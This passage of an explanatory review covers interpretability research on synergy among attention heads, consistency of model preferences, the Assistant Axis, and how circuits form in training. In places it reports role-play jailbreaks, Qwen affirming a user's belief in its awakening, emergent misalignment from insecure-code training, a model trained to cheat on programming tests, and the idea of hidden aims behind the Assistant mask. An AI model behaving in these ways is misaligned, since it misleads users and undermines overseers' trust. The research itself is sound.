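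The choice of definition matters for ordinary logic gates too. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1. With fair, independent inputs, each input gives 0.31 bits about the output, and the two together give 0.81 bits. The synergy is 0.50 bits under the minimum rule, but 0.19 bits if independent inputs are taken to share no information. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) uses the same gate to illustrate another definition, in which synergy is the most information someone could reveal about the output without revealing anything about either input alone. Under that definition, the synergy is 0.31 bits.

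### More than two sources

The number of terms grows quickly because synergy and redundancy can combine. With sources A, B and C, the same information might be available both from A alone and from B and C together. Every such list of alternatives needs its own term, as long as no group on the list contains another. Two sources need 4 terms, three need 18, four need 166 and five need 7,579. Williams and Beer note that a system of nine variables (eight sources and a target) needs more than 5 × 10²². Treating GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads as sources would require vastly more.

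Riedl and Rosas consider the full decomposition intractable for six or more variables, but researchers rarely need all of it. They can calculate only the terms that interest them, study small groups, or first combine the heads into a few modules. They can also use a single summary number, though it can mislead. Williams and Beer showed that one popular summary gives the same score, 1 bit, when each of three sources is a copy of the target and when the target can be determined only from all three together.

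The decomposition also has a mathematical problem. Let A and B be independent fair bits, let C be their exclusive-or, and let the target be all three. The target contains 2 bits of information, because any two of its bits determine the third. A is available either directly or from B and C together, which accounts for 1 bit, and the same reasoning gives 1 bit each for B and C. If independent sources share nothing, these are three separate terms that add up to 3 bits, more than the target contains. *Reconsidering unique information* (2014) proved that no definition can satisfy Williams and Beer's axioms, make independent sources share nothing in such cases, and keep every term non-negative. *Partial Information Decomposition When Some Sources Are Known* (2026) adds that with three or more sources, non-negative terms are also incompatible with a natural rule for what happens when someone already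 knows one of the sources.

*Multivariate Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) constructs two systems that agree on every term but differ in total information. This shows a failure in the method of counting information, but doesn't prove that no account of the parts can add up to the whole. The system with three bits is easy to explain, since C is the exclusive-or of A and B.

### A synergistic core in the middle layers

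Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, measured synergy across whole language models. They studied Gemma 3, Llama 3, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek V2 Lite. DeepSeek is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks, called experts. The researchers treated these experts as the parts of DeepSeek and attention heads as the parts of the other models. For heads, the method was:

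1. They gave each model 60 prompts, ranging from correcting "He go to school every day" to writing a story about a child who can speak to animals, and had it generate 100 tokens in reply.
2. At each token, they recorded the length of each head's output vector, a single number for how strong the output was.
3. For every pair of heads, they calculated how much the two numbers at one token revealed about the two numbers at the next, and divided this information into 16 terms. They counted as synergy whatever the pair carried synergistically at both tokens, and defined redundancy in the same way.
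4. They averaged each head's scores over all its pairs, ranked the heads by synergy and by redundancy, and subtracted one rank from the other.

Heads in the middle layers, where the J-space also lies, came out as the most synergistic, while those in the early and late layers were mostly redundant. To see whether this pattern came from the transformer architecture alone, the researchers examined copies of Pythia-1B saved at different points in training. At the start, the scores showed no pattern across the layers. The peak in the middle emerged gradually as the model learned.

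Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues then removed heads, or experts in DeepSeek, starting with the most synergistic. In all four models they tested, this changed the next-token probabilities more than removing them in random order. They also added random noise to part of each model and gave it mathematics problems. Accuracy fell most when the noise was in the most synergistic 25% of heads, and less when it was in random heads. Noise in redundant heads had the smallest effect, as one would expect if other heads carry the same information.

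The researchers also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, updating only half of its heads in each run. With reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, updating the synergistic half worked better than updating a random half (Hedges' g ≈ 1.4) or the redundant half (g ≈ 5.0). Hedges' g is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread within each group. Each group had only five runs, and if their results were very similar, even a modest gain in accuracy would produce a large g. When the model instead learned from worked solutions, the choice of heads made no significant difference.

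These experiments show that the ranking picks out heads that matter, but they are weaker evidence that the heads matter because of synergy. The most synergistic heads are mostly in the middle layers, so removing them also concentrates the damage there, while random removal spreads it across layers. Comparing high-scoring and low-scoring heads within the same layer would help separate the two explanations. Other researchers have removed middle layers with little loss. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues reply that those studies used tasks that don't require a model to combine much information, which is plausible but needs testing.

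The definition of redundancy is another concern. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues say they use Williams and Beer's rule, while Riedl and Rosas describe the study as using the simpler minimum. Suppose two heads never affect each other, but each changes slowly enough that its strength at one token gives 1 bit about its strength at the next. If the target is the future of both heads, this resembles the case of two independent bits, and the minimum rule finds 1 bit of synergy between these unrelated heads. The study's measure is more elaborate but relies on the same kind of comparison, so slowly changing heads might inflate it. An untrained network isn't a sufficient control, because training may also affect how slowly the heads change.

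### Emergence as synergy

Riedl and Rosas want to use synergy to decide which claims of emergence are justified. Researchers apply the word "emergence" to language models, groups of AI agents and teams of people working with AI, but without a common standard nobody can compare or properly dispute their claims. Riedl and Rosas propose that a system's behaviour is "emergent only if it carries synergistic information about task-relevant outcomes". This definition is about information, so it differs from both weak and strong emergence as philosophers define them.

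One of their tests uses a number V that summarises the state of the whole system, such as how closely a response is keeping to its topic:

Ψ = I(V now; V later) − the sum of I(each part now; V later)

If Ψ is positive, V carries more information about its own future than the parts do when their separate contributions are added together. The measure can detect synergy among any number of parts, but it subtracts redundant information once for every part that carries it. If ten heads all carry the same bit about V's future, the formula subtracts ten bits, so a negative result is inconclusive.

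Rosas is also an author of the synergistic-core study, so his support for it isn't independent, but he and Riedl acknowledge that its results concern only pairs of components and warn that such scores can't detect higher-order combinations. That could be a serious omission. For example, if a target is 1 exactly when an odd number of three fair bits are 1, all three bits together determine it, but no pair gives any information about it.

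*A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) examined groups of three heads in the early layers of three language models, including GPT-2 and BERT. Every group it measured was redundant. This matches what Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues found in the early layers, but it doesn't show whether groups of three or more heads are synergistic in the middle layers.

### Whether synergy sets a principled limit

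Studying parts one at a time will miss synergy, the information that exists only in their combination, as happened with neuron 0 in the Space Invaders network. But researchers can also study parts together, so synergy doesn't rule out explaining the whole by studying its parts.

Wang and colleagues' name circuit has to compute an exclusive-or. Suppose the sentences mention Mary and John in either order, and either of them may be the giver. Knowing only that the giver was named second doesn't reveal whether the recipient is Mary or John, and neither does knowing only that Mary was named first. Together, these facts show that it is Mary. The information is entirely synergistic, yet Wang and colleagues could explain how one group of heads passes on the position of the giver's repeated name and another uses it to choose between the names.

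Synergy among many parts can have a short explanation too. For example, a target might be 1 when an odd number of 144 fair bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. Any 143 of the bits give no information about the target, but the rule fits in a sentence. A simple mechanism can compute it by combining the bits one at a time, so synergy among all 144 doesn't require a part that reads them all at once. If someone instead filled in a table of answers for all 2¹⁴⁴ combinations at random, the target would be highly synergistic and have no short explanation. A high synergy score can therefore occur with or without a short explanation, so it can't establish a principled limit on explanation.

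The score also doesn't show what the parts compute. Exclusive-or and its opposite, which gives 1 when two bits match, both have 1 bit of synergy. The synergistic-core study leaves out even more, because it records only the strength of each head's output. Two heads could score as highly synergistic whether they were combining botany with grammar or doing something else. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues suggest measuring synergy at individual tokens to find combinations that circuit researchers should examine, which seems a sensible use of the score.

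Similar measures may be more informative about continuity, where the parts can be passages of text. Halder and colleagues measured how much each step in a model's written reasoning contributes to the final answer, given the steps before it. A step that mostly repeats earlier information is highly redundant. Steps that work out 3x and 2y are synergistic if the answer is 3x + 2y. Their measure was over 10 percentage points more accurate at identifying repetitive steps than the methods they compared it with. It can therefore help locate where a line of reasoning stops progressing, but it doesn't show what inside the model causes the repetition.

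Models often do worse when a user spreads instructions over several messages, even though they can still read every message. Riedl and Rosas also predict that, if this happens because models fail to process the instructions jointly, performance should fall most on tasks where the answer depends on combining them, and hardly at all where each message contains enough information by itself.

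## Whether a model behaves as one character, and what represents it

Synergy scores describe how parts or steps combine within one response, not whether a model keeps the same character across conversations. A steady tone can hide contradictory answers, and people who use an assistant every day tend to assume that its character is steady. So it's worth finding out how consistent models are before looking inside the network for the cause.

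### Choices that fit one ranking

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether a model's preferences agree with one another. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot". They showed 23 models two descriptions at a time and asked which outcome each model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They repeated the questions with the options in both orders and used the answers to estimate the probability that a model prefers one outcome to the other.

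If the preferences are consistent, one list of scores should reproduce them. Each outcome gets an average score μ and a spread σ, and the model should prefer x to y with this probability:

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ converts the difference into a probability, so that equal averages give 50% and a difference of one unit gives 84%. Mazeika and colleagues fitted the scores to some of a model's choices and checked how well the scores predicted the rest. The predictions were more accurate for larger models.

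They also looked for cycles, where a model prefers a parrot to a bicycle, a bicycle to a kettle, and a kettle to a parrot. A model that chose at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples. In the largest models, the rate was below 1%. A linear readout of the activations could also predict the scores, in larger models almost as well as the fitted list, which suggests that the network represents something like the ranking.

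A model's ranking partly predicted its free answers. When asked questions such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models named their top-ranked option more than 60% of the time. But models could also contradict their rankings. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, yet it may deny this preference when asked directly.

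The ranking may belong to the character the model is playing rather than to the network as a whole. Mazeika and colleagues also had Llama 3.3 70B answer as various American politicians would, and the resulting preferences divided clearly into left and right. The same weights can therefore produce different rankings for different characters, and the ranking in the main experiment is probably the default Assistant's. Larger models' rankings also resembled each other more, which Mazeika and colleagues suspect is due to overlapping training data. Some of the consistency may therefore just be common opinion that large models absorb from the same texts.

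### Preferences that don't affect the work

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether language models work harder for outcomes they prefer, as people usually do for causes they care about. They first repeated the ranking experiment with seven models, and the fitted scores predicted 94.4% of the remaining choices on average. They then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, and told it that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if its entry won. The outcome came from the top third of the model's ranking in one version and from the bottom third in the other. A panel of language models compared the two entries without knowing which was which.

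| Comparison | How often the first version won |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against dispreferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Urging the model to do well against not urging it | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance, although the other three show that the models could write better or worse and that the judges could tell the difference. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that consistent choices are not evidence that a preference motivates a model elsewhere. A more charitable reading is that the models do work of the same quality for any acceptable cause, as a good doctor treats patients equally well whether or not she likes them. That would also be a consistent trait, but even then, nobody could have predicted the models' effort from their rankings.

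Consistency may also fail when the question asks for an amount. If a model estimates that a traveller would pay $300 for one flight and $220 for another, it should also estimate that $80 would compensate the traveller for taking the second instead of the first. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested six models on such judgements about flights, apartments and hotels and found large, persistent inconsistencies. These don't directly contradict Mazeika and colleagues' results, because the judgements were about another person's preferences, but they are a reason not to generalise from A-or-B choices to all of a model's statements about value.

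### Scattered errors and systematic ones

Another way to measure consistency is to give a model the same task many times. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, did this at least 30 times per question and divided the model's errors into two parts. Bias is the part that repeats, as when a model keeps choosing the same wrong answer. Variance is the part that changes from one attempt to the next. Their measure is the share of the total error that comes from variance:

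error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance / error

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Errors were more scattered on questions that took the models longer to reason about. Those questions were also harder, but difficulty can't fully explain the pattern, because longer attempts at the same question also had more scattered errors while being about as accurate as shorter ones.

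Larger Qwen3 models' errors were less scattered than smaller models' on easy questions, but equally or more scattered on the hardest ones, though this trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues expect that when advanced systems fail at complex tasks, they will usually fail inconsistently rather than by pursuing a stable goal of their own.

Critics objected that this measure isn't what people normally mean by incoherence, and *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* makes the objection at length. A simple calculation supports them. Suppose a model's code passes a certain test in 90% of attempts. If a failure counts as an error of 1, the model's average error is 0.10, of which 0.01 is bias squared and 0.09 is variance, so its error-incoherence is 90%. A model that passes in only 10% of attempts has an average error of 0.90, of which 0.81 is bias squared and 0.09 is variance, so its error-incoherence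 is 10%. The model that passes more often therefore has nine times the error-incoherence. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that the measure can rise while the total error falls.

One critic imagined a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, and asked whether those numbers should reassure anyone that it wouldn't coherently pursue harmful goals. Sohl-Dickstein, who co-wrote the hot mess paper, replied that this would be a much better position to be in, and that he trusts simple measurements more than thought experiments for predicting how future systems will fail. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that some of the results also fit an explanation unrelated to the models. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the results but argues that a single number mixes failures with different causes and remedies.

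The measure bears only indirectly on character, because it needs a correct answer to compare with. A model might make a different arithmetic error every time and still be consistently polite. In a more relevant example, Hägele and colleagues repeatedly asked Sonnet 4 an open-ended question about being disconnected, and it responded differently nearly every time. So a model can be very consistent about which of two outcomes it prefers but quite inconsistent when describing its attitude in its own words.

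### The Assistant Axis

The consistency that does exist might come from a representation of the character itself. In January 2026, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, reported a direction that measures how far a model is acting as its usual Assistant. They found it in three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, by the same method:

1. They listed 275 roles, among them a gamer, an oracle and a hive, and wrote five instructions for playing each one.
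2. They had the model answer 240 questions under each instruction, which gave 1,200 answers per role. One question asked how it viewed people who take credit for others' work.
3. They discarded answers in which the model hadn't taken on the role, as judged by another language model.
4. They averaged the residual stream over all the tokens of the remaining answers, which gave a vector for each role.
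5. They did the same for the model's answers as itself, and subtracted the average of the role vectors.

axis = average activation as the Assistant − average activation across the roles

Because every role answered the same questions, the topics should largely cancel out, leaving whatever distinguishes the Assistant from other characters.

In a second analysis, Lu and colleagues looked for the directions along which the role vectors differed most, without specifying which vector was the Assistant's. The leading direction ran from bards and ghosts at one end to reviewers and consultants at the other, and the default Assistant was very close to the consultants' end. This direction was similar to the axis (their cosine similarity in the middle layer was above 0.71, where 1 means the same direction). The roles were also arranged similarly along it in all three models.

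Changing a model's position on the axis changes who seems to be speaking. When Lu and colleagues told Qwen that it was a debugger and asked its name, it answered that it was Qwen, a language model. After they pushed its activations away from the Assistant, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Pushing further often produced mystical or theatrical prose.

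Pushing towards the Assistant made the models harder to manipulate. Some users get harmful answers by telling a model to play a character who would give them, and without steering this worked in 65% to 89% of the researchers' tests. Constant steering can also spoil ordinary answers, so Lu and colleagues developed a gentler method that acts only when the model moves too far from the Assistant:

h′ = h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

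Here h is the activation, v is the axis and τ is the minimum for h·v, the activation's position on the axis. The formula raises h·v to τ if it is lower and otherwise changes nothing. In Qwen and Llama, applying the formula in several layers reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four tests of ability.

The axis also has some meaning in base models, which have only learned to predict text. Lu and colleagues took it from post-trained models and applied it to the corresponding base models. Given the opening "My job is to", the base models then more often continued in the voice of a therapist or consultant and less often described a religious purpose. The Assistant therefore seems to draw on kinds of helpful people who already appeared in the pretraining text.

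### When conversations drift

Lu and colleagues then had other language models play the user in long conversations, 100 on each of four subjects. The models stayed near the Assistant's end of the axis during coding and writing help, but moved away when the user discussed emotional problems or pressed them about AI consciousness. In one conversation, a user who thought Qwen was awakening mentioned that their family was worried. Qwen replied, "You're not losing touch with reality." When the researchers replayed the user's messages with the minimum in place, Qwen's answers were more guarded.

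The wording of the user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the model's next response fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous response. The model's position therefore seems to depend mainly on the current message. Long conversations seem to drift because the messages become more intimate or more insistent, rather than because the model gradually forgets who it is, as the word "drift" suggests.

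A model can also move back towards the Assistant character during a conversation. In another example, a user instructed Qwen to play a broker of inside information, and it did, but ordinary requests for explanations brought it back towards the Assistant. When the user then asked how to get a fake passport, Qwen refused in half of the repeated runs, although it had consistently given unethical information before.

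If this holds generally, an assistant's consistency comes partly from what its users ask for. Most ask for explanations, corrections and code, and these requests bring out the same character each time. A model might look much less consistent if people made stranger requests. But Lu and colleagues used simulated users and tested no frontier models or models trained in long reasoning, so it is uncertain whether this applies to today's best assistants.

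### Several features in one Assistant

The axis averages over everything that separates the Assistant from other characters, so it can't show whether the Assistant is one thing or many. *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, August 2026) looked for the parts that make up the Assistant in Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small Google model, using sparse autoencoders at three of its 34 layers. The model answered emotional messages, sometimes as itself and sometimes as a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot or a dog called Poppy. It also wrote stories about characters who felt various emotions.

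Danilov and colleagues collected features that were active at "you", at "I" and at the tokens between the user's message and the reply. They discarded features that were rare, that were about equally active in every setting, or that depended on the exact wording of the prompt. They then added and subtracted each remaining feature in the model and kept the 529 that had consistent effects on its writing.

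Only 15 of these introduced Assistant-like behavior. Four early features made the model step outside its role and discuss how it would play the part. Six gave a character the Assistant's habits, such as comforting the user or asking whether it could help. The other five affected identity, for example by making a character describe itself as an AI. As a check, the researchers tried 50 random directions at each layer, and none had any of these effects.

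Most of the features for habits and identity stayed active, to varying degrees, when the model played a role. One feature, which makes the model validate the user's feelings, was active in at least 99.5% of replies from the Assistant and from each of the four characters. These features were nearly always inactive in stories, except for one early feature for being an AI. Danilov and colleagues conclude that a role keeps a core of the Assistant and adds to it, while a character in a story lacks this core.

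The study may not quite show that. Anyone replying to an upset user, whether an assistant or a janitor, has a reason to comfort them, while a character in a story has no user to comfort. So part of the "Assistant core" might be a set of features for answering someone. This explanation works less well for the narrow late feature that represents Gemma as a Google language model, which was still active in 11% to 68% of replies, depending on the character.

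Two other early features distinguished immersed from detached writing. When Danilov and colleagues subtracted them, the model stopped speaking as the dog or the robot and wrote like an assistant attempting an impression. One of the two was active in 4.3% of ordinary Assistant replies. When the user expressed stress, this rose to 23%, and the reply could become theatrical, with stage directions. This looks like a small-scale version of the drift that Lu and colleagues measured. A similar change developed over several turns in a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, while Gemma switched at once.

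The researchers found no feature that produced only the Assistant's way of speaking, which seems to be how the model writes when the features for immersion are inactive. A direction like the Assistant Axis would still capture this, because it is the difference between two averages and doesn't show whether the Assistant has a feature or lacks one. The study used only four roles and replies of 50 tokens, and the feature labels depend partly on another language model's judgement, which the researchers checked against human labels.

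### Narrow training that changes the whole character

Training a model in one trait can change others, which suggests that its traits aren't all independent habits. In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user, and the model then gave malicious answers to some questions that had nothing to do with code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

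Later that year, a team at OpenAI used a sparse autoencoder to compare models before and after training of this kind. Several features had become more active, and the team called the most influential one a "toxic persona" feature. In ordinary text, it was most active on the words of morally questionable characters. Adding it to a normal model produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from a misaligned model reduced them. This is causal evidence that a few features for a type of character can affect a model's behavior on many subjects.

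In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues found a related pattern using the Jacobian lens. They examined a model that had been trained on invented documents about cheating on programming tests, had then learned to cheat in practice, and afterward misbehaved more widely. They gave it 40 ordinary programming requests. When one request was for a program to check credit card numbers, the lens showed "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" as the model began its answer. In a version of the model without this training, such words hardly ever appeared.

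These words were strongest when the researchers made the answer begin with "I". This suggests that the disposition may be tied to the model's identity, which would help explain why it spread beyond cheating on tests. But the words didn't appear on prompts unrelated to programming, so the model's character hadn't changed completely.

### The Assistant's point of view

Gurnee and colleagues also compared a finished model with its base version, and their results suggest that post-training gives the Assistant a special position. In one test, a user mentioned taking a dose of Tylenol and said the pain was gone. Before the end of the user's message, the lens showed "safe" for 1,000 mg and "dangerous" for 8,000 mg in the finished model. In the base model, it showed "pain", "now" and "feels" for both doses. The two models still gave similar answers in tests like this one.

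Unlike a base model, a finished assistant doesn't have to predict what the user will write next, so training can reuse the positions in the user's message to prepare the Assistant's reaction. When users mentioned a bereavement while asking about something practical, words such as "sorry" and "grief" came up earlier in the finished model than in the base model, although the researchers tried only nine such messages.

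The Assistant's perspective also seems to remain when the model plays someone else. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude 40 roles, including a cynic, a demon and a poet, and the lens often showed "disclaimer" or "fictional" just before the reply. These words didn't rank highly when Claude answered as itself, or in the base model given the same conversations. Gurnee and colleagues used a different method and a much larger model than Danilov and colleagues, and their result fits the earlier finding that part of the Assistant remains when a model plays a role.

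Such a perspective doesn't necessarily control what the model writes. The researchers asked Claude to choose between pairs of outcomes with no obviously right answer, such as better animal welfare and cheaper food. They then started Claude's answer with the option it liked less. The lens showed "BUT" much more strongly than in the base model or when they supplied a factual error. Claude still argued for the supplied option in 88% of cases, compared with only 3% when the supplied answer was factually wrong or clearly wrong for some third person.

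Here the model's preference was still detectable inside it, but its text expressed the opposite view. Its character would therefore have looked fairly consistent through the lens, despite seeming inconsistent to someone reading only the text. This evidence is only a readout, because Gurnee and colleagues didn't test how removing or strengthening the "BUT" would affect the answer.

### One character selected from many

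*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes a general account of these findings. During pretraining, a language model learns to simulate many kinds of characters because it has to predict what they would write. Post-training then brings out one of them, the Assistant, and refines it. In this account, the network is like an actor or author who can produce many characters, and users talk to one of those characters.

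This explains why the Assistant Axis has an effect in base models and why consultants and reviewers lie so close to the Assistant. It also explains emergent misalignment, as Envisioning's short reference entry *Persona selection model* describes. Insecure code is more typical of a dark character than of a helpful one, so training on it makes the model more likely to play the dark character, who behaves badly on other subjects too.

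A simpler explanation is that a model has many separate habits and no character, and that the habits look alike because developers rewarded the same manner on every subject. This view easily explains Zhou and Ackerman's results, since a habit of choosing some outcomes needn't affect how well a model writes essays. Emergent misalignment is hard to explain this way, because if the habits were separate, training on one subject shouldn't alter so many others.

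Another rival view is that the character is a mask, and that the network behind it may have aims of its own that the Assistant's behaviour wouldn't reveal. A popular meme depicts the language model as a shoggoth, a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's fiction, holding up a smiling face. None of the experiments here gives direct evidence of such aims, but most were designed to find characters and would probably have missed anything else. The paper proposing the persona selection model leaves open how completely that model explains a system's behaviour.

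It's also possible that post-training starts by selecting a character and ends by building something new. Marks and colleagues compare the Assistant to a character in a story that the model generates. Danilov and colleagues found that Gemma's story characters lacked the Assistant's features, and Gurnee and colleagues found Assistant reactions in places where the base model had none. These findings suggest that the Assistant is no longer just one character among many, though they don't refute the selection hypothesis, which allows for refinement. Lu and colleagues could still be right that models represent the Assistant with the same machinery as other characters.

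### What a single direction can explain

The Assistant Axis affects the whole model, much as the central offices in Ryle's example affect the whole university. It does well on two of the tests for an explanation. Lu and colleagues used a model's position on the axis to predict whether it was likely to misbehave, and they changed its behaviour by moving it along the axis.

The predictions are fairly rough. In one experiment, the model's position on the axis after playing a role correlated at 0.39 to 0.52 with how often it then gave harmful answers, which corresponds to 15% to 27% of the variation. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon led to more harmful answers. The axis measures how far the model has moved from its usual character but gives little information about which character it has moved to. Other directions supply some of that information,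 and between 4 and 19 of them, depending on the model, accounted for 70% of the differences between roles.

The axis does less well on the third test, which is to show why the parts fit together. Pushing a model towards the Assistant makes it more likely to call itself an AI and to refuse harmful requests, but the direction doesn't explain how the network does either. Some earlier circuits must process the user's message and set the model's position on the axis, and later ones must turn that position into particular words.

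Tracing those connections looks like an engineering problem. Researchers could treat the axis as a target in an attribution graph and look for the features that feed it, and Danilov and colleagues have begun to identify its components. The task may be harder if the representation isn't linear. Lu and colleagues think the assumption of a single linear direction is probably flawed, and that some of the Assistant's character may be in the weights without ever appearing explicitly in the activations. Researchers couldn't find such a disposition by reading the activations, even though it would affect every conversation.

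The base models may help explain why the traits come as a set. In the text that people write, someone who gives patient, practical advice is also likely to be calm and courteous, so representing those qualities together would help a network predict what such a person writes. If so, the traits were already connected before anyone trained the model to be an assistant.

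## How training makes the parts fit together

If a model's traits occur together because they occurred together in its training text, that explains where its character came from, but not how the network produces it. The same distinction applies to circuits. Researchers can ask how one attention head uses another's output, and also why the network contains two heads that work together when nobody designed either. They work together because, during training, gradient descent adjusted all the weights together to reduce a single error.

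### Two parts and one error

During training, a model predicts the next token of a text, and the software calculates a loss, a number that is higher when the model gave the right token less probability. For every weight, the software works out whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss. It then changes all the weights slightly in the directions that lower the loss, and repeats these steps many thousands of times.

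Suppose an early head signals with strength a that a sentence's subject is plural, and a later neuron responds to the signal with strength b. Their joint effect on the verb is ab, and the right effect is 1. This simplifies a toy model with three learned quantities from Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* With a learning rate η, which sets the size of each step, training works like this:

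loss = ½(1 − ab)²

change in a = η × b × (1 − ab)

change in b = η × a × (1 − ab)

The change in a depends on b. If b is zero, nothing responds to the head's signal, so changing the signal wouldn't affect the loss and a stays the same. If b is positive, a rises. If b is negative, meaning the neuron responds to the signal as if the subject were singular, a falls and may become negative too, in which case the two reversals cancel out. Training therefore adjusts each part to suit what the other already does, using only how the loss responds to changes in that part.

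The table shows ab when η is 0.1 and both parts start at 0.01, and when a starts there but b is already 1.

| Steps | Both parts learning | Only a learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| 20 | 0.0045 | 0.88 |
| 40 | 0.17 | 0.99 |
| 60 | 0.93 | 1.00 |

When both have to learn, almost nothing happens for a long time because each is waiting for the other, and then both improve quickly.

Training can also link distant parts of a text. A prediction late in a line of verse depends, through attention, on activations at earlier tokens, so an error at the rhyme changes the weights that produced those activations. This could be how gradient descent produced the planned rhymes that Lindsey and colleagues found, though nobody rewarded the model for planning.

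Joint optimisation is a correct but very general explanation of coherence, and alone it doesn't answer Kelly's question about when parts combine well and when they fail to. It applies equally to a model that stays on topic and one that drifts off topic after a page. It also doesn't determine how a network is organised. The loss in the example depends only on the product, so 2 and ½ give the same loss as 1 and 1, and the starting values determine which pair training reaches. Joint optimisation also gives no reason to expect the parts to work together in situations unlike the training data. In ordinary pretraining, the model predicts existing texts, so the loss is never calculated on a long passage that the model is writing itself.

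### A head that needs a partner

Researchers can learn more by watching particular circuits form. Induction heads are a good example because they depend on an attention head in an earlier layer.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reports on 34 transformers studied during training. The researchers measured how much better each model predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In models with more than one layer, the difference stayed below 0.15 nats until the model had read about 2.5 billion tokens. By 5 billion it had risen to roughly 0.4 nats, where it remained. This means the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at the later position. Induction heads appeared in the same period. An induction head needs a head in an earlier layer to work with, so one-layer models formed none, and they never gained much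 from a longer text.

This matters for continuity because the models' predictions largely stopped improving after about 50 tokens before the change, but afterwards kept improving as the text got longer. The change also caused a characteristic mistake. In the opening of *Harry Potter*, the models got better at completing "Dursleys" but worse at predicting "Potter" after "Mrs", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier times "Mrs" appeared.

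To test whether the need for a partner was holding the models back, Olsson and colleagues built its contribution into the attention heads. They let each head mix a token's key with the key of the token before it, in a proportion s that the model could learn:

new key at token j = s × key at j + (1 − s) × key at j − 1

One-layer models then learned to use the longer text, and deeper models learned to do so earlier than before. Removing the induction heads from small models without MLP layers took away nearly all of this ability.

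The evidence for large models is only correlational, and for some of them Olsson and colleagues had just 15 snapshots of training. They also suggest another explanation: the models may have first learned to combine layers at this point, and induction heads were just one result. If so, the parts of a model may have become able to work together in many ways at about the same time.

### Letting one part learn at a time

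Singh and colleagues went further by controlling parts of a circuit while the rest learned. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences containing two labelled handwritten characters, followed by a repeat of one character, whose label the model had to predict. The labels changed at random from one sequence to the next, so memorising them didn't help. The models got stuck at 50% accuracy, choosing between the two labels in the sequence, and then improved abruptly to nearly 100%.

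The researchers then repeated the training with some of the circuit's activations supplied from the start. When they supplied the first layer's activations, the abrupt stage lasted about 75,000 steps instead of 200,000. When they supplied everything except the step that copies the label to the output, the model learned that step smoothly and without a delay, as *a* does in the example when *b* is already 1. They concluded that the delay came from three parts that had to develop together: one that records the previous token, one that finds the match, and one that copies the label.

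This explains more than the general account does. The full circuit formed later when there were more kinds of characters, because matching took longer to learn, and also when there were more labels, because copying took longer.

The study also suggests why networks contain so many backup parts, which had puzzled McGrath and colleagues. Singh and colleagues' models had eight heads in the second layer. Any one of them could learn the task alone, but all eight together learned it faster. In the finished model, the strongest head scored about 98% by itself, and so did the other seven together. The spare heads may therefore exist because they sped up learning, at least in these very small models.

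### Stages of learning

Researchers in developmental interpretability follow a whole network through training and try to identify the stages at which its structure changes. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) describes the field as an attempt to explain training as a sequence of sudden transitions, which depend on the geometry of the loss across all possible settings of the weights.

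The mathematics comes from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which different weights can produce identical behaviour, as 2 and ½ do in the example. Roughly, the theory gives each region of possible weights a score, where lower is better:

score = nL + λ ln n

Here n is the number of training examples and L is the lowest loss in the region. λ measures complexity and is smaller when more of the nearby settings do almost equally well. Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.50 and a λ of 2, and a more elaborate one has a loss of 0.49 and a λ of 10. The simple solution scores better up to about 7,100 examples, and the elaborate one scores better after that. A learner can therefore switch suddenly to a different kind of solution even though the data accumulate steadily.

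The formula describes an ideal learner that takes every possible setting of the weights into account, while gradient descent follows a single path through them, so researchers have to check how well the formula describes real training. Even if it describes training well, a transition shows when the network's organisation changed, and researchers still have to work out which circuits changed and how.

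### How circuits might come to share a format

An induction head depends on only a few other components, but many circuits seem to read from and write to the J-space. In a commentary published alongside Dehaene and Naccache's, Nanda suggests how training could have led so many circuits to use the same directions.

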